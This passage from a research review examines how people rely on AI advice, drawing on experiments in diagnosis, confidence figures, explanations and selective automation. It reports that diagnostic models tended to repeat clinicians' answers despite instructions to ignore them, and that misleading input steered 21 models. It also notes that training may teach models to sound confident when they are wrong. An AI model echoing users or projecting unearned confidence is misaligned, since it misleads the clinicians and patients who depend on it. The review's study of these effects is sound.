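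The researchers also found that forcing helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than it helped others, though this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, these people chose both the right ingredient and the best substitute for 11% of meals with forcing, up from 2% without it, while everyone else went from 3% to 6%. The two groups gained about equally in choosing the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% for people who enjoy demanding thought and from 9% to 26% for everyone else.

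Giving advice only on request seems an attractive compromise because it leaves people alone when they know the answer. How well it works depends on whether they know when they need help. Imagine someone who is right 70% of the time and asks an AI for help in the 40 cases out of 100 where they feel unsure. The AI is right 80% of the time, and the person always follows it.

| | Right when sure (60 cases) | Right after asking the AI (40 cases) | Joint accuracy |
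|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence is a good guide | 51 | 32 | 83% |
| Confidence is no guide | 42 | 32 | 74% |

A person with good self-knowledge does better than the AI alone, but nine confident mistakes still go unchecked because the person never asks about them.

People may also ask for advice almost every time. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave more than 3,000 people six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was almost always wrong. In one experiment people had to request the advice, and in another it appeared automatically. Some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one.

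| Share of "I don't know" answers | No AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Advice on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Automatic advice, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| Automatic advice, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

Participants who had to click a button to see advice still requested it on an average of 5.3 of the six questions, or 4.5 with money at stake, so the extra step gave them almost no protection. In the experiment with advice on request and no money at stake, participants got 28% of answers right without the AI and 11% with it. In an earlier experiment of the same kind, access to the AI raised people's average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

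An AI that is always wrong is an extreme test. With an accurate AI, it would be sensible to follow the advice instead of answering "I don't know". These participants also had little knowledge of their own to use, unlike someone looking at a photograph of a meal. The result matters most for professionals facing a case beyond their knowledge, when the right decision may be to order a test or refer the patient. An interface that offers only "accept" and "reject" doesn't include those options.

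### Diagnosis with language models

Recent research has moved from single labels to conversations. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases based on real patients. A customised version of GPT-4 gave its opinion either before or after the doctors wrote their own. It then compared the two opinions, criticised both and invited discussion. Doctors listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Other doctors scored the answers without knowing where they came from.

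| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second. This difference was statistically significant, though Everett and colleagues call the trial exploratory.

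The score without AI comes from the first answers of the AI-second group. After seeing the AI's opinion, these doctors improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%. Unlike the veterinary radiologists, they were willing to revise, perhaps because the AI gave them reasons and a critique instead of a triangle. Some of the improvement may also have come from looking at the case a second time, since no group reconsidered its answers without the AI.

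In the AI-second system, doctors pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case, and the AI tended to repeat them despite instructions to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI went second, compared with 3% when it went first. The trial's comparison is therefore less fair, because it sets an independent first opinion against a second opinion that the doctor had influenced.

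Other models have the same weakness. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 of them on diagnostic cases. All 21 put the right diagnosis among their top three more often when the researchers added an expert's view, and less often when they added a misleading view.

Showing the AI the clinician's first answer defeats the purpose of collecting it. In the earlier example, if the AI copied the clinician in half of all cases, its accuracy would fall from 80% to 75%, and disagreements would expose only 12 of the clinician's 30 errors instead of 24. Telling the AI to disregard the clinician's answer is not enough, so a safer design gives it only the case, stores its answer, and compares the two answers only once both are final.

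### Checking a finished decision

Agudo and colleagues conclude that people should decide first and then use the AI as a second opinion that warns them of possible errors. They also suggest that another person or a committee settle disagreements between the person and the AI, because participants who had to do so alone often gave up a correct answer.

An AI that shows its advice only when it disagrees would interrupt people less than one that shows it for every case. If a doctor is right 90% of the time and an AI 95%, and their errors are independent, they disagree in 14 of every 100 cases. The doctor is wrong in about nine or ten of those, so most of the warnings are worth reading. In about one case in 200, both are wrong and no warning appears. The weaker pair in the earlier example would produce 38 warnings per 100 cases, 14 of them false alarms.

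The experiments so far don't test this arrangement directly, because their participants saw the AI's opinion whether or not it agreed with them. One risk is that a doctor may treat silence as confirmation, although a system that has broken down is silent too. Another is that someone who knows the AI will check every decision may take less care in making it, just as participants in the flight-simulator experiments stopped watching a reliable routine.

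### Time, irritation and empty answers

Judgement-first systems don't always take longer. The veterinary radiologists spent about three minutes on each X-ray in both groups. In the trial with language models, doctors took an average of 631 seconds per case when the AI went first and 688 when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance. But six of the 43 doctors in the AI-second group did not always follow the instructions, and some of them pasted in the case without any answers of their own. Excluding those six raised the average to 723 seconds, so answering before the AI seems to have added about a minute and a half. A fixed 30-second wait amounts to 50 minutes over 100 cases, and it applies even when the person has already finished thinking.

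People's reactions vary more than the time does. Veterinary radiologists called the AI useful for 36% of images when they saw its results from the start, but for only 17% when they saw them afterwards. Some radiologists complained that the AI's mistaken flags made them spend time looking for findings they eventually decided weren't there. In the hiring experiment, by contrast, people who saw the ranking after making a choice were more satisfied with their decisions, and their confidence in their hiring skills grew faster. Most of them had already chosen well, so the ranking usually confirmed their choice. At least 95% of the doctors in each group of the language-model trial said they would use the tool in their daily work, but they had volunteered for a study of AI and probably liked the idea before they began.

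A first answer is also easy to fake. Doctors skipped the step in a single paid session with a researcher present, so people who face it 50 times a day will probably skip it more often. If they can see or guess the AI's answer, they can copy it, and the disagreements disappear. If they click yes or no at random, an AI that is right 80% of the time will be right in 80% of the agreements and 80% of the disagreements, so a disagreement gives no information about whether the AI is right.

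Default settings make this worse. In the X-ray experiment, every answer started at "no" with a likelihood of 0%, and participants left about three quarters of the likelihoods unchanged. Many of those were probably correct, since most findings were absent, but the record doesn't show whether participants considered a finding before leaving it at "no". A form with no default would require a choice, but making 33 choices for each X-ray would be tedious enough to encourage careless clicking.

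Employers can look for empty answers by tracking the accuracy of first answers over time. A clinician whose first answers have fallen from 70% correct to 55% has either lost skill or stopped trying. A hospital could also require a first answer in only a random tenth of cases. In the rest, it would not know whether the clinician's own answer differed from the AI's. But the step would take less time overall and might feel less routine, and the hospital would still learn how well its clinicians diagnose without the AI.

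## How the advice is worded and explained

A doctor who disagrees with an AI needs a way to work out which is right. Designers can add information such as a confidence figure, an explanation, the arguments against the recommendation or a link to a source. This information improves reliance only if it helps people tell right advice from wrong.

### Confidence in a single case

A system's overall accuracy is a single figure, but its confidence can vary from case to case. Confidence figures are *calibrated* if, at each level of confidence, they match how often the AI is right. For example, it should be right on 80% of the cases it marks 80%. Calibration alone doesn't make the figures useful. An AI that is right 75% of the time and marks every case 75% is perfectly calibrated, but its figures can't help anyone find the cases it gets wrong.

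Showing a person the AI's confidence in each case raises joint accuracy above the AI's own only when the person does better than the AI on the cases where it is unsure. Suppose an AI reports 95% confidence on 60 of 100 cases and 60% on the other 40, and these figures match how often it is right. The AI alone gets 81 cases right. A person who follows it on the first 60 and decides the other 40 without it will reach 85% joint accuracy if they are right on 70% of those 40. If they are right on only 55%, joint accuracy falls to 79%, which is worse than following the AI throughout.

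In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered, saw information from the AI and then chose between their own prediction and the AI's. Half of them also read how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. These participants chose the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, as the designers wanted, but their final accuracy did not clearly improve.

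Participants working alone were right 65% of the time, and the AI 75%. The AI was more accurate at every level of confidence, so even when it was unsure, participants' own answers were less likely to be right. When it was confident, they usually agreed with it already. The experiment also had only 36 people in each group, so it could have missed a small gain.

The AI's confidence figures in that experiment were well calibrated, but many systems are overconfident. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for this. Their 200 participants watched coloured dots for one second, saw the AI's answer about which colour was more common and its confidence in that answer, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence figure could help. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned whether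 it had been right after each of the 50 rounds.

| AI's confidence figures | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to discount figures that were too high and to raise ones that were too low. Reversed figures were much harder, and 44% of the people who saw them never learned to use them well. But the conditions were very good for learning, because people saw the answer after every round and the AI was wrong in half of the rounds. With an AI that rarely errs, people would need far longer to discover that its "99.9%" is too high.

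Telling people about poor calibration can also make them distrust advice that is mostly good. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), most participants who had help judging the AI's calibration noticed when it was overconfident or underconfident, but they also trusted it less. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites an experiment in which people did better when the AI appeared more confident than it should have been. This fits the signal detection experiments, where people gave good advice too little weight. Inflated confidence would correct that habit, but it would also lead people to give more weight to the AI's mistakes, and anyone who discovered the exaggeration would have reason to ignore the confidence figures.

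### The case for explanations, and two disappointing experiments

A person can use a confidence figure to judge how much to doubt the advice, but not to find out what might be wrong with it. An explanation could show that. In a 2016 example from Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, an explanation revealed that a model was using the snow in photographs to distinguish wolves from huskies. Anyone who saw this would stop trusting the model to classify a husky in the snow. If explanations regularly exposed bad reasons like this one, people could reject bad advice and accept the rest.

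Early experiments seemed to confirm this, because people became more accurate when the AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these experiments was much more accurate than the people using it. Anything that persuaded people to follow it more would have raised their scores, whether or not they understood the explanation. For a fairer test, they chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as its users. It was right 84% of the time for beer and book reviews and 65% for the LSAT questions described earlier.

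The study recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, or to answer the LSAT questions. Everyone who had an AI's help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an LSAT answer. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw which words had influenced it. Explanations brought no clear gain on the other two tasks either.

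For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. For book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did about five points better when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were obvious to most readers. Explanations may do little harm when people can easily see the AI's errors, but people also need explanations least in those cases.

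In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues tested explanations on 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists. Each clinician chose antidepressants for 17 fictional patients, five without advice and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI. Five specialists had already scored each drug for each patient as 0 (worst choice), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). Without advice, the clinicians' choices averaged 0.357.

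| Explanation | Average score, right advice | Average score, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty (the advice is "based on" diagnosis codes) | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Relevant prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong advice clearly lowered scores, most of all when it came with facts from the patient's history. Fischer (2024), in *Calibrating Reliance on Decision Support Systems*, reasonably cites this result as evidence that explanations don't solve overreliance. But the experiment does not establish that explanations made wrong advice more harmful. The statistically significant difference was from no advice, and the difference between wrong advice with an explanation (0.262) and without one (0.298) is small enough to be chance.

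Underreliance was also a large problem. The recommendations alone would have scored 0.667, yet clinicians who saw them averaged 0.356, the same as without advice. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. The researchers had labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so the clinicians could not learn that the advice was usually good.

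### When an explanation makes checking easier

*In Search of Verifiability* suggests that such results occur because most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, while a person deciding a case needs to know whether the answer is correct. For example, a list of the words that most influenced the AI does not establish whether a review is fake. Words that fit what the reader already believed seem to confirm the AI's verdict, and the reader can usually explain away words that don't fit.

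An explanation is more useful when it makes the AI's advice quick to check. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, the only way to check is to solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Because checking a path is much quicker than finding one, even an AI less accurate than the person can save work without adding errors. If the path does cross a wall, that path is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out.

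Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, the person and the AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but people did as well without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were published, and how well an explanation lets people verify an answer is a matter of degree. An experiment that varies how easy the answer is to check would be better evidence.

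Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran several experiments for *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Their 731 participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. This reduced overreliance in large mazes but made no clear difference in small or medium ones, which people could solve without much help. When the AI described its path in words ("left, left, up, right"), people overrelied about as much as those who saw no path, presumably because following the directions was tedious. A bonus of 50 cents per maze instead of one cent also reduced overreliance.

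The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Suppose a right answer earns 50 cents and the AI is wrong 20% of the time. Checking then gains 10 cents on average. If solving the maze takes 15 cents' worth of effort, a rational worker accepts the AI's answer unchecked. Suppose instead that the worker can follow a highlighted path for 5 cents' worth of effort and solves the maze only when the path fails. Checking then takes 8 cents' worth of effort on average, so it is worth doing. If the AI improves and is wrong only 5% of the time, checking gains 2.5 cents but takes 5.75 cents' worth of effort, so the worker stops, even though the explanation is as clear as before. To keep people checking, an explanation has to become easier to check as the AI becomes more accurate.

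In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to zero. However, only 15 people saw this version, and a system that could mark its own mistakes would not need anyone to check it. The ordinary highlighted paths also made mistakes unusually easy to spot, because every wrong answer came with a path that visibly went through a wall. An AI's explanation for a wrong diagnosis, by contrast, may look sound.

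Newer evidence suggests that explanations written by language models can help, at least for some tasks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each. The AI answered six of the ten correctly. Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw either its probabilities for all the options, an explanation by a human expert taken from Bansal and colleagues' materials, or an explanation by ChatGPT-5.

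| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations seem to have helped people both accept the AI's correct answers and reject its wrong ones, and this group scored higher than the AI's own 60%. A gain of 24 points over the bare answer is large enough to take seriously, even with only 20 people in each group. But nobody answered the LSAT questions without the AI, so the experiment can't show whether people did better with it than they would have alone. The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for error correction, and one of them is probably a copying mistake. Even people with the best explanations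 left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

The benefit disappeared on visual puzzles in which people had to find the missing panel of a pattern. Every form of AI advice raised accuracy from about 25% to between 54% and 61%, and nothing shown alongside the answer made a clear further difference. People who saw a language model's explanation corrected only 16% of the AI's errors. In a separate experiment, 27 people solved such puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer and was 49% after they saw an explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation. The results may differ between tasks because some explanations are easier to check. A reader can compare a verbal argument with the question line by line, but has to translate a verbal description of shapes back into the picture, as with the written directions through the maze.

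Results in medicine are similarly mixed. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* scored 76 dermatologists on the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles. They averaged 79.9% with an AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when it also gave its reasons. Thirty-four improved, but 20 got worse. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone and 87.7% accurate with an AI. Heatmaps then showed them which areas of the image had influenced the AI, but the surgeons still had to judge what was there. Accuracy rose only to 88.5%, and 31% of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the heatmaps got worse.

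The 2026 meta-analysis linked explanations to larger gains from AI, which fits the LSAT result with language models. Older explanations were mostly word lists and heatmaps, while newer ones are often arguments a reader can test. Neither the meta-analysis nor the LSAT result supports adding explanations to every system, so a designer has to ask whether an explanation would help users catch wrong answers faster.

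### Counterarguments, second opinions and questions

A system can also give people something other than a recommendation and the reasons for it, such as the evidence on both sides. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this by highlighting both the positive and the negative words in a review. They also tried an "adaptive" version that added the counterargument only when the AI's confidence was low. People who saw this version agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but they were no more accurate overall. Doubting the AI helped only if they also found the right answer themselves. Fischer describes similar results from Cabitza and colleagues, whose physicians liked seeing evidence for and against a diagnosis but did not become more accurate.

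Another option is a second opinion from a colleague or a different AI. In experiments Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin published in 2024, people who always saw a second opinion followed less of the AI's wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice, whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. Two AI models trained on similar data may also make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement reassures people without giving them much new information.

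Fischer proposes adding a component that asks questions to prompt the doctor to examine the AI's recommendation. If the AI suggests flu because the patient has a headache, the component might ask whether the headache is really the symptom to focus on. It might ask whether the doctor would choose the same treatment for a patient two years older, which could expose an arbitrary age limit in the software. It could also ask about facts the AI never received, such as the patient's circumstances at home. Haselager and colleagues proposed a related idea, "reflection machines", in 2023.

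No trial with doctors supports either proposal. The nearest evidence that Fischer cites is an experiment by Danry and colleagues, in which people made better judgments when the AI phrased its explanations as questions. That is encouraging, but a question only helps someone who can answer it. Fischer also worries that frequent questions would become a nuisance. If 99 of 100 recommendations are right, a doctor who answers the questions carefully will nearly always agree with the AI's recommendation, and may soon start clicking through the questions without thinking. Asking only when the AI's confidence is low would reduce the burden, but doctors would then get no questions about its confident mistakes.

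### Language models and the wording of doubt

Older decision aids usually gave a label or a number, whereas language models write whole paragraphs, which can be as fluent when wrong as when right. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but it found no studies that tested this directly. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which human raters often preferred confident answers whether or not they were correct. Developers use such ratings to train models, so training may add to the problem by teaching models to sound sure.

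The most direct remedy is to word uncertain answers as uncertain. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and were right more often. Impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but") had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. As with confidence figures, the benefit depends on whether the answers worded as uncertain are the ones more likely to be wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and that the effect of confidence depended substantially on the quality of the explanation. Even well-placed uncertain wording may therefore have little effect if a persuasive explanation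 follows it.

Sources give people a way to check an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a follow-up by Kim and colleagues, people who saw sources relied less on wrong answers and more on right ones, a combination most other designs fail to produce. The researchers add that junk sources or broken links would presumably not help. Students in Ouyang and Narechania's study rarely opened references, so in everyday use many people may be reassured by links they never click.

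The same research identified contradictions within an answer as another warning sign. Language models sometimes give a conclusion that doesn't follow from their reasons, and an attentive reader can notice this without knowing the subject. Unlike sources, contradictions appear by accident, and a better model will produce fewer of them. Its remaining errors will be harder to spot if the answers containing them are consistent.

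### Three interventions compared

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three ways of changing a language model's advice. Its 400 participants answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of objects in two photographs of jars, one with 403 chickpeas and one with 856 jellybeans. They answered alone, then again after reading advice written by GPT-4o. The researchers made the LSAT advice right half the time, and the jar advice ranged from far too low to far too high.

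One group saw the advice as the model wrote it. A second saw the same advice with a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. A third saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted, in red if the model had given the word a probability below about 37% and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. The fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out the answer themselves. The table covers LSAT questions on which the participant's first answer differed from the advice.

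| Advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 44% | 110% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 127% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 114% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 63% | 121% |

Someone who ignores the quality of the advice scores about 100% in the last column. Highlighting words and leaving out the answer helped people reject wrong advice, but these groups also seemed to follow correct advice less often, so the changes mainly lowered reliance. Only the disclaimer clearly improved the balance between rejecting wrong advice and following correct advice. Final accuracy did not differ clearly between the groups.

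In the jar task, none of the changes to the advice improved appropriate reliance. Leaving out the final number had the largest effect. The share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who resisted unhelpful advice rose from 15% to 43%. Many people apparently decided that calculating the number themselves was not worth the effort.

The evidence that the disclaimer worked is weaker than it looks, because the researchers made 12 such comparisons across the two tasks, and one result at p = 0.04 could easily be chance. Participants were not supposed to consult outside sources, so the reminder to verify could only make them reread. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a disclaimer that appears under every answer. Since the same disclaimer accompanies right and wrong advice, people can't use it to tell which answers to doubt.

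Highlighting has a different flaw, because a model's probability for a word measures how likely the model was to choose that word, not how likely the claim is to be true. A model may give "large" a low probability in a correct sentence because "big" would also fit, yet give a false date a high one. People who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones.

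### What developers ask of their models

In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them to express uncertainty when it matters to the user. It ranks possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong.

The ranking doesn't specify how sure a model should be before it answers without hedging. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 10 points, a hedged right answer 8, declining to answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −5 and a confident wrong answer −10. The model should then answer confidently when it has at least a 71% chance of being right, hedge between 38% and 71%, and decline to answer below that. If a confident mistake loses 50 points instead of 10, as it might for a drug dose, the model should hedge until its chance of being right reaches 96%. A model can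 follow such a policy only if it is well calibrated, meaning that it estimates its own chance of being right accurately.

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, for example, while someone who wants to improve their own skills needs a different kind of help. This rule is about whether people should depend on the model at all. It offers less guidance on recognising a wrong answer, since a person can be happy to delegate their code and still miss a bug in it.

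### Measuring reliance in a conversation

To test whether such rules work, researchers must measure what users do with a model's answers, but the usual measures are poorly suited to conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues give three reasons. A person in a conversation may not accept or reject advice at any single moment. A long answer can be partly right, and a person may adopt only some of it. Questions about careers or relationships may have no agreed right answer.

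One proposal is to measure how much of a model's text remains in the user's final version, how the model's influence builds up over a conversation, and whether people open sources or ask follow-up questions. Text comparisons show little about reliance without a record of checking, because someone who checks a good draft thoroughly and changes nothing leaves the same final text as someone who never read it.

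Their other main proposal is to judge reliance by whether people achieve what they wanted, if necessary days or weeks later. They define overreliance as relying on the model and not getting the result one wanted. This lets researchers study advice that has no right answer, but it also brings back the problem of luck that Fok and Weld raised. A person who follows sensible advice about a job interview but isn't hired because another candidate was stronger would count as overrelying. A comparison group that receives no advice, or different advice, would show how often people fail anyway.

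## Deciding some cases without a person

Every design described so far leaves the final decision to a person. A designer can instead let the AI decide some or all cases alone. Supporters of this accuracy-first view argue that once an AI is much more accurate than its users, most of the changes they make to its answers are mistakes. They conclude that the remedy is a better AI and fewer people checking it.

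### The argument in medicine

In 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla and two co-authors made this case in the leading medical journal *JAMA*. According to *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, they expect AI working alone to provide better care than doctors in medical work that consists mainly of thinking, whether or not the doctors use AI. *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (Emanuel, 2026) limits the forecast to some tasks and gives it a date.

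*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply by Emanuel and co-author Abe Baker-Butler to Wachter's criticism of the essay. Their best evidence is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real patient visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. Doctors then saw the patient and made their own recommendations, which were worse than the AI's even though the doctors could see what it had recommended. This answers the complaint that AI does well only on tidy written cases. But some doctors may not have read the AI's recommendation, so some of the worse choices may not have been decisions to overrule it.

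Other evidence supports this. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI alone scored slightly higher than doctors who used it. Both meta-analyses found that people working with AI do worse on average than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler also argue that keeping a doctor involved can harm patients. They compare it to rejecting self-driving cars in favour of human drivers with automatic safety features, who by their figures would kill 70% more people. If an AI is right 95% of the time and a doctor using it is right 92% of the time, involving the doctor adds three wrong decisions per 100 patients.

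John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objects that some of the studies in the *JAMA* essay are simulations and that others contradict its conclusion.

### Microsoft's diagnostic study

Some of the best numbers supporting the accuracy-first view come from a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the test. The AI receives a short case summary without the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests until it is ready to commit to a diagnosis. A "gatekeeper" program answers from the full case record, or invents a realistic test result if the record has none. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors.

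Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports how the system compared with generalist physicians, who could consult reference materials on the hard cases.

| Simulated cases | AI right | Physicians right |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| Typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

When the gap is this large, a doctor has few chances to correct the AI. If the doctor and the AI make mistakes independently, then out of every 100 hard cases, only the AI is right in 53 and only the doctor is right in 6. A doctor who insisted on their own answer in a random fifth of the disagreements would lose about 11 right diagnoses and gain about one, so accuracy would fall from 83% to about 74%.

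That calculation is only an illustration, because the study compared physicians with the AI and did not test them together. A doctor who saw the AI's reasoning might choose much better than at random. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) notes that such hard cases normally go to specialists, who took no part, and that much of the system's improvement came from better underlying models rather than from Microsoft's way of coordinating them. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation could not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a hospital study.

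### Which cases to automate

An AI that is more accurate than a person on average may still be less accurate on the cases it is unsure about. Selective automation lets the AI decide the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a person. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) works out how confident the AI should be to decide a case alone.

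Their task was to judge whether statements were true or false. For each statement, the AI gives a calibrated probability, *x*, that it is true. If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when *x* is above 50% and "false" when it is below, so its chance of being right is whichever is larger, *x* or 1 − *x*. *V*(*x*) is the chance that a person who sees *x* classifies the statement correctly. The rule is to automate a case whenever:

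*V*(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

Suppose the AI gives a statement an 81% chance of being true. Deciding alone, it would answer "true" and be right 81% of the time. People who saw that figure were right about 79% of the time, so the AI should decide. At 50%, the AI would be right only half the time, while people were right 62% of the time, so a person should decide.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone right | Person right after seeing the probability | Who should decide |
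|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | Person |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy its answer. Automation helps in this experiment only because people give good advice too little weight.

The method doesn't require a theory of why people respond as they do, because *V*(*x*) already includes the effects of laziness, distrust and anything people know that the AI doesn't. The method does assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the designer words it or which other cases the AI has already decided. If that holds, a designer can measure *V*(*x*) once and predict the results of designs that nobody has tried.

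### Testing the predictions

Agarwal and colleagues tested this in two stages. In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They could search the web and saw an estimate of the probability that each statement was true from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. They earned 35 cents for each right answer and a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%), but they did better than the AI when it was unsure and worse when it was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide alone when its probability was below 33% or above 69%.

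In September 2024, a new group of 2,000 people judged eight statements under each of five designs. The table gives each design's accuracy as predicted from the first stage, its actual accuracy in the second, and the human time per statement, counting automated statements as zero.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Seconds of human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |
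| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The largest error was for people working without AI, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also slightly easier for people.

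The close match for the two automated designs is partly a result of the method, because participants judged only the statements left to people and the researchers calculated the AI's accuracy on the others from its own probabilities. The three-level design is a harder test, because people decided every statement and saw figures that summarised a range of probabilities. The prediction for that design was still less than a point too high.

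Selective automation beat full automation by 1.6 points and took less than half as much human time as the designs in which people decided every case. Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from dividing the cases well rather than from people and the AI working on the same case.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how well a statistical rule could do by combining each person's stated probability with the AI's. It reached 75.3%, compared with 74.9% for selective automation, so a designer would gain almost nothing in this task by merging people's own answers with the AI's.

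### Effort and overconfidence

People put in less effort when they saw the AI's probability. They spent about 45 seconds on a statement, compared with 48 without it, and clicked the search link for 37% of statements instead of 42%. They spent about 40% less time when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%.

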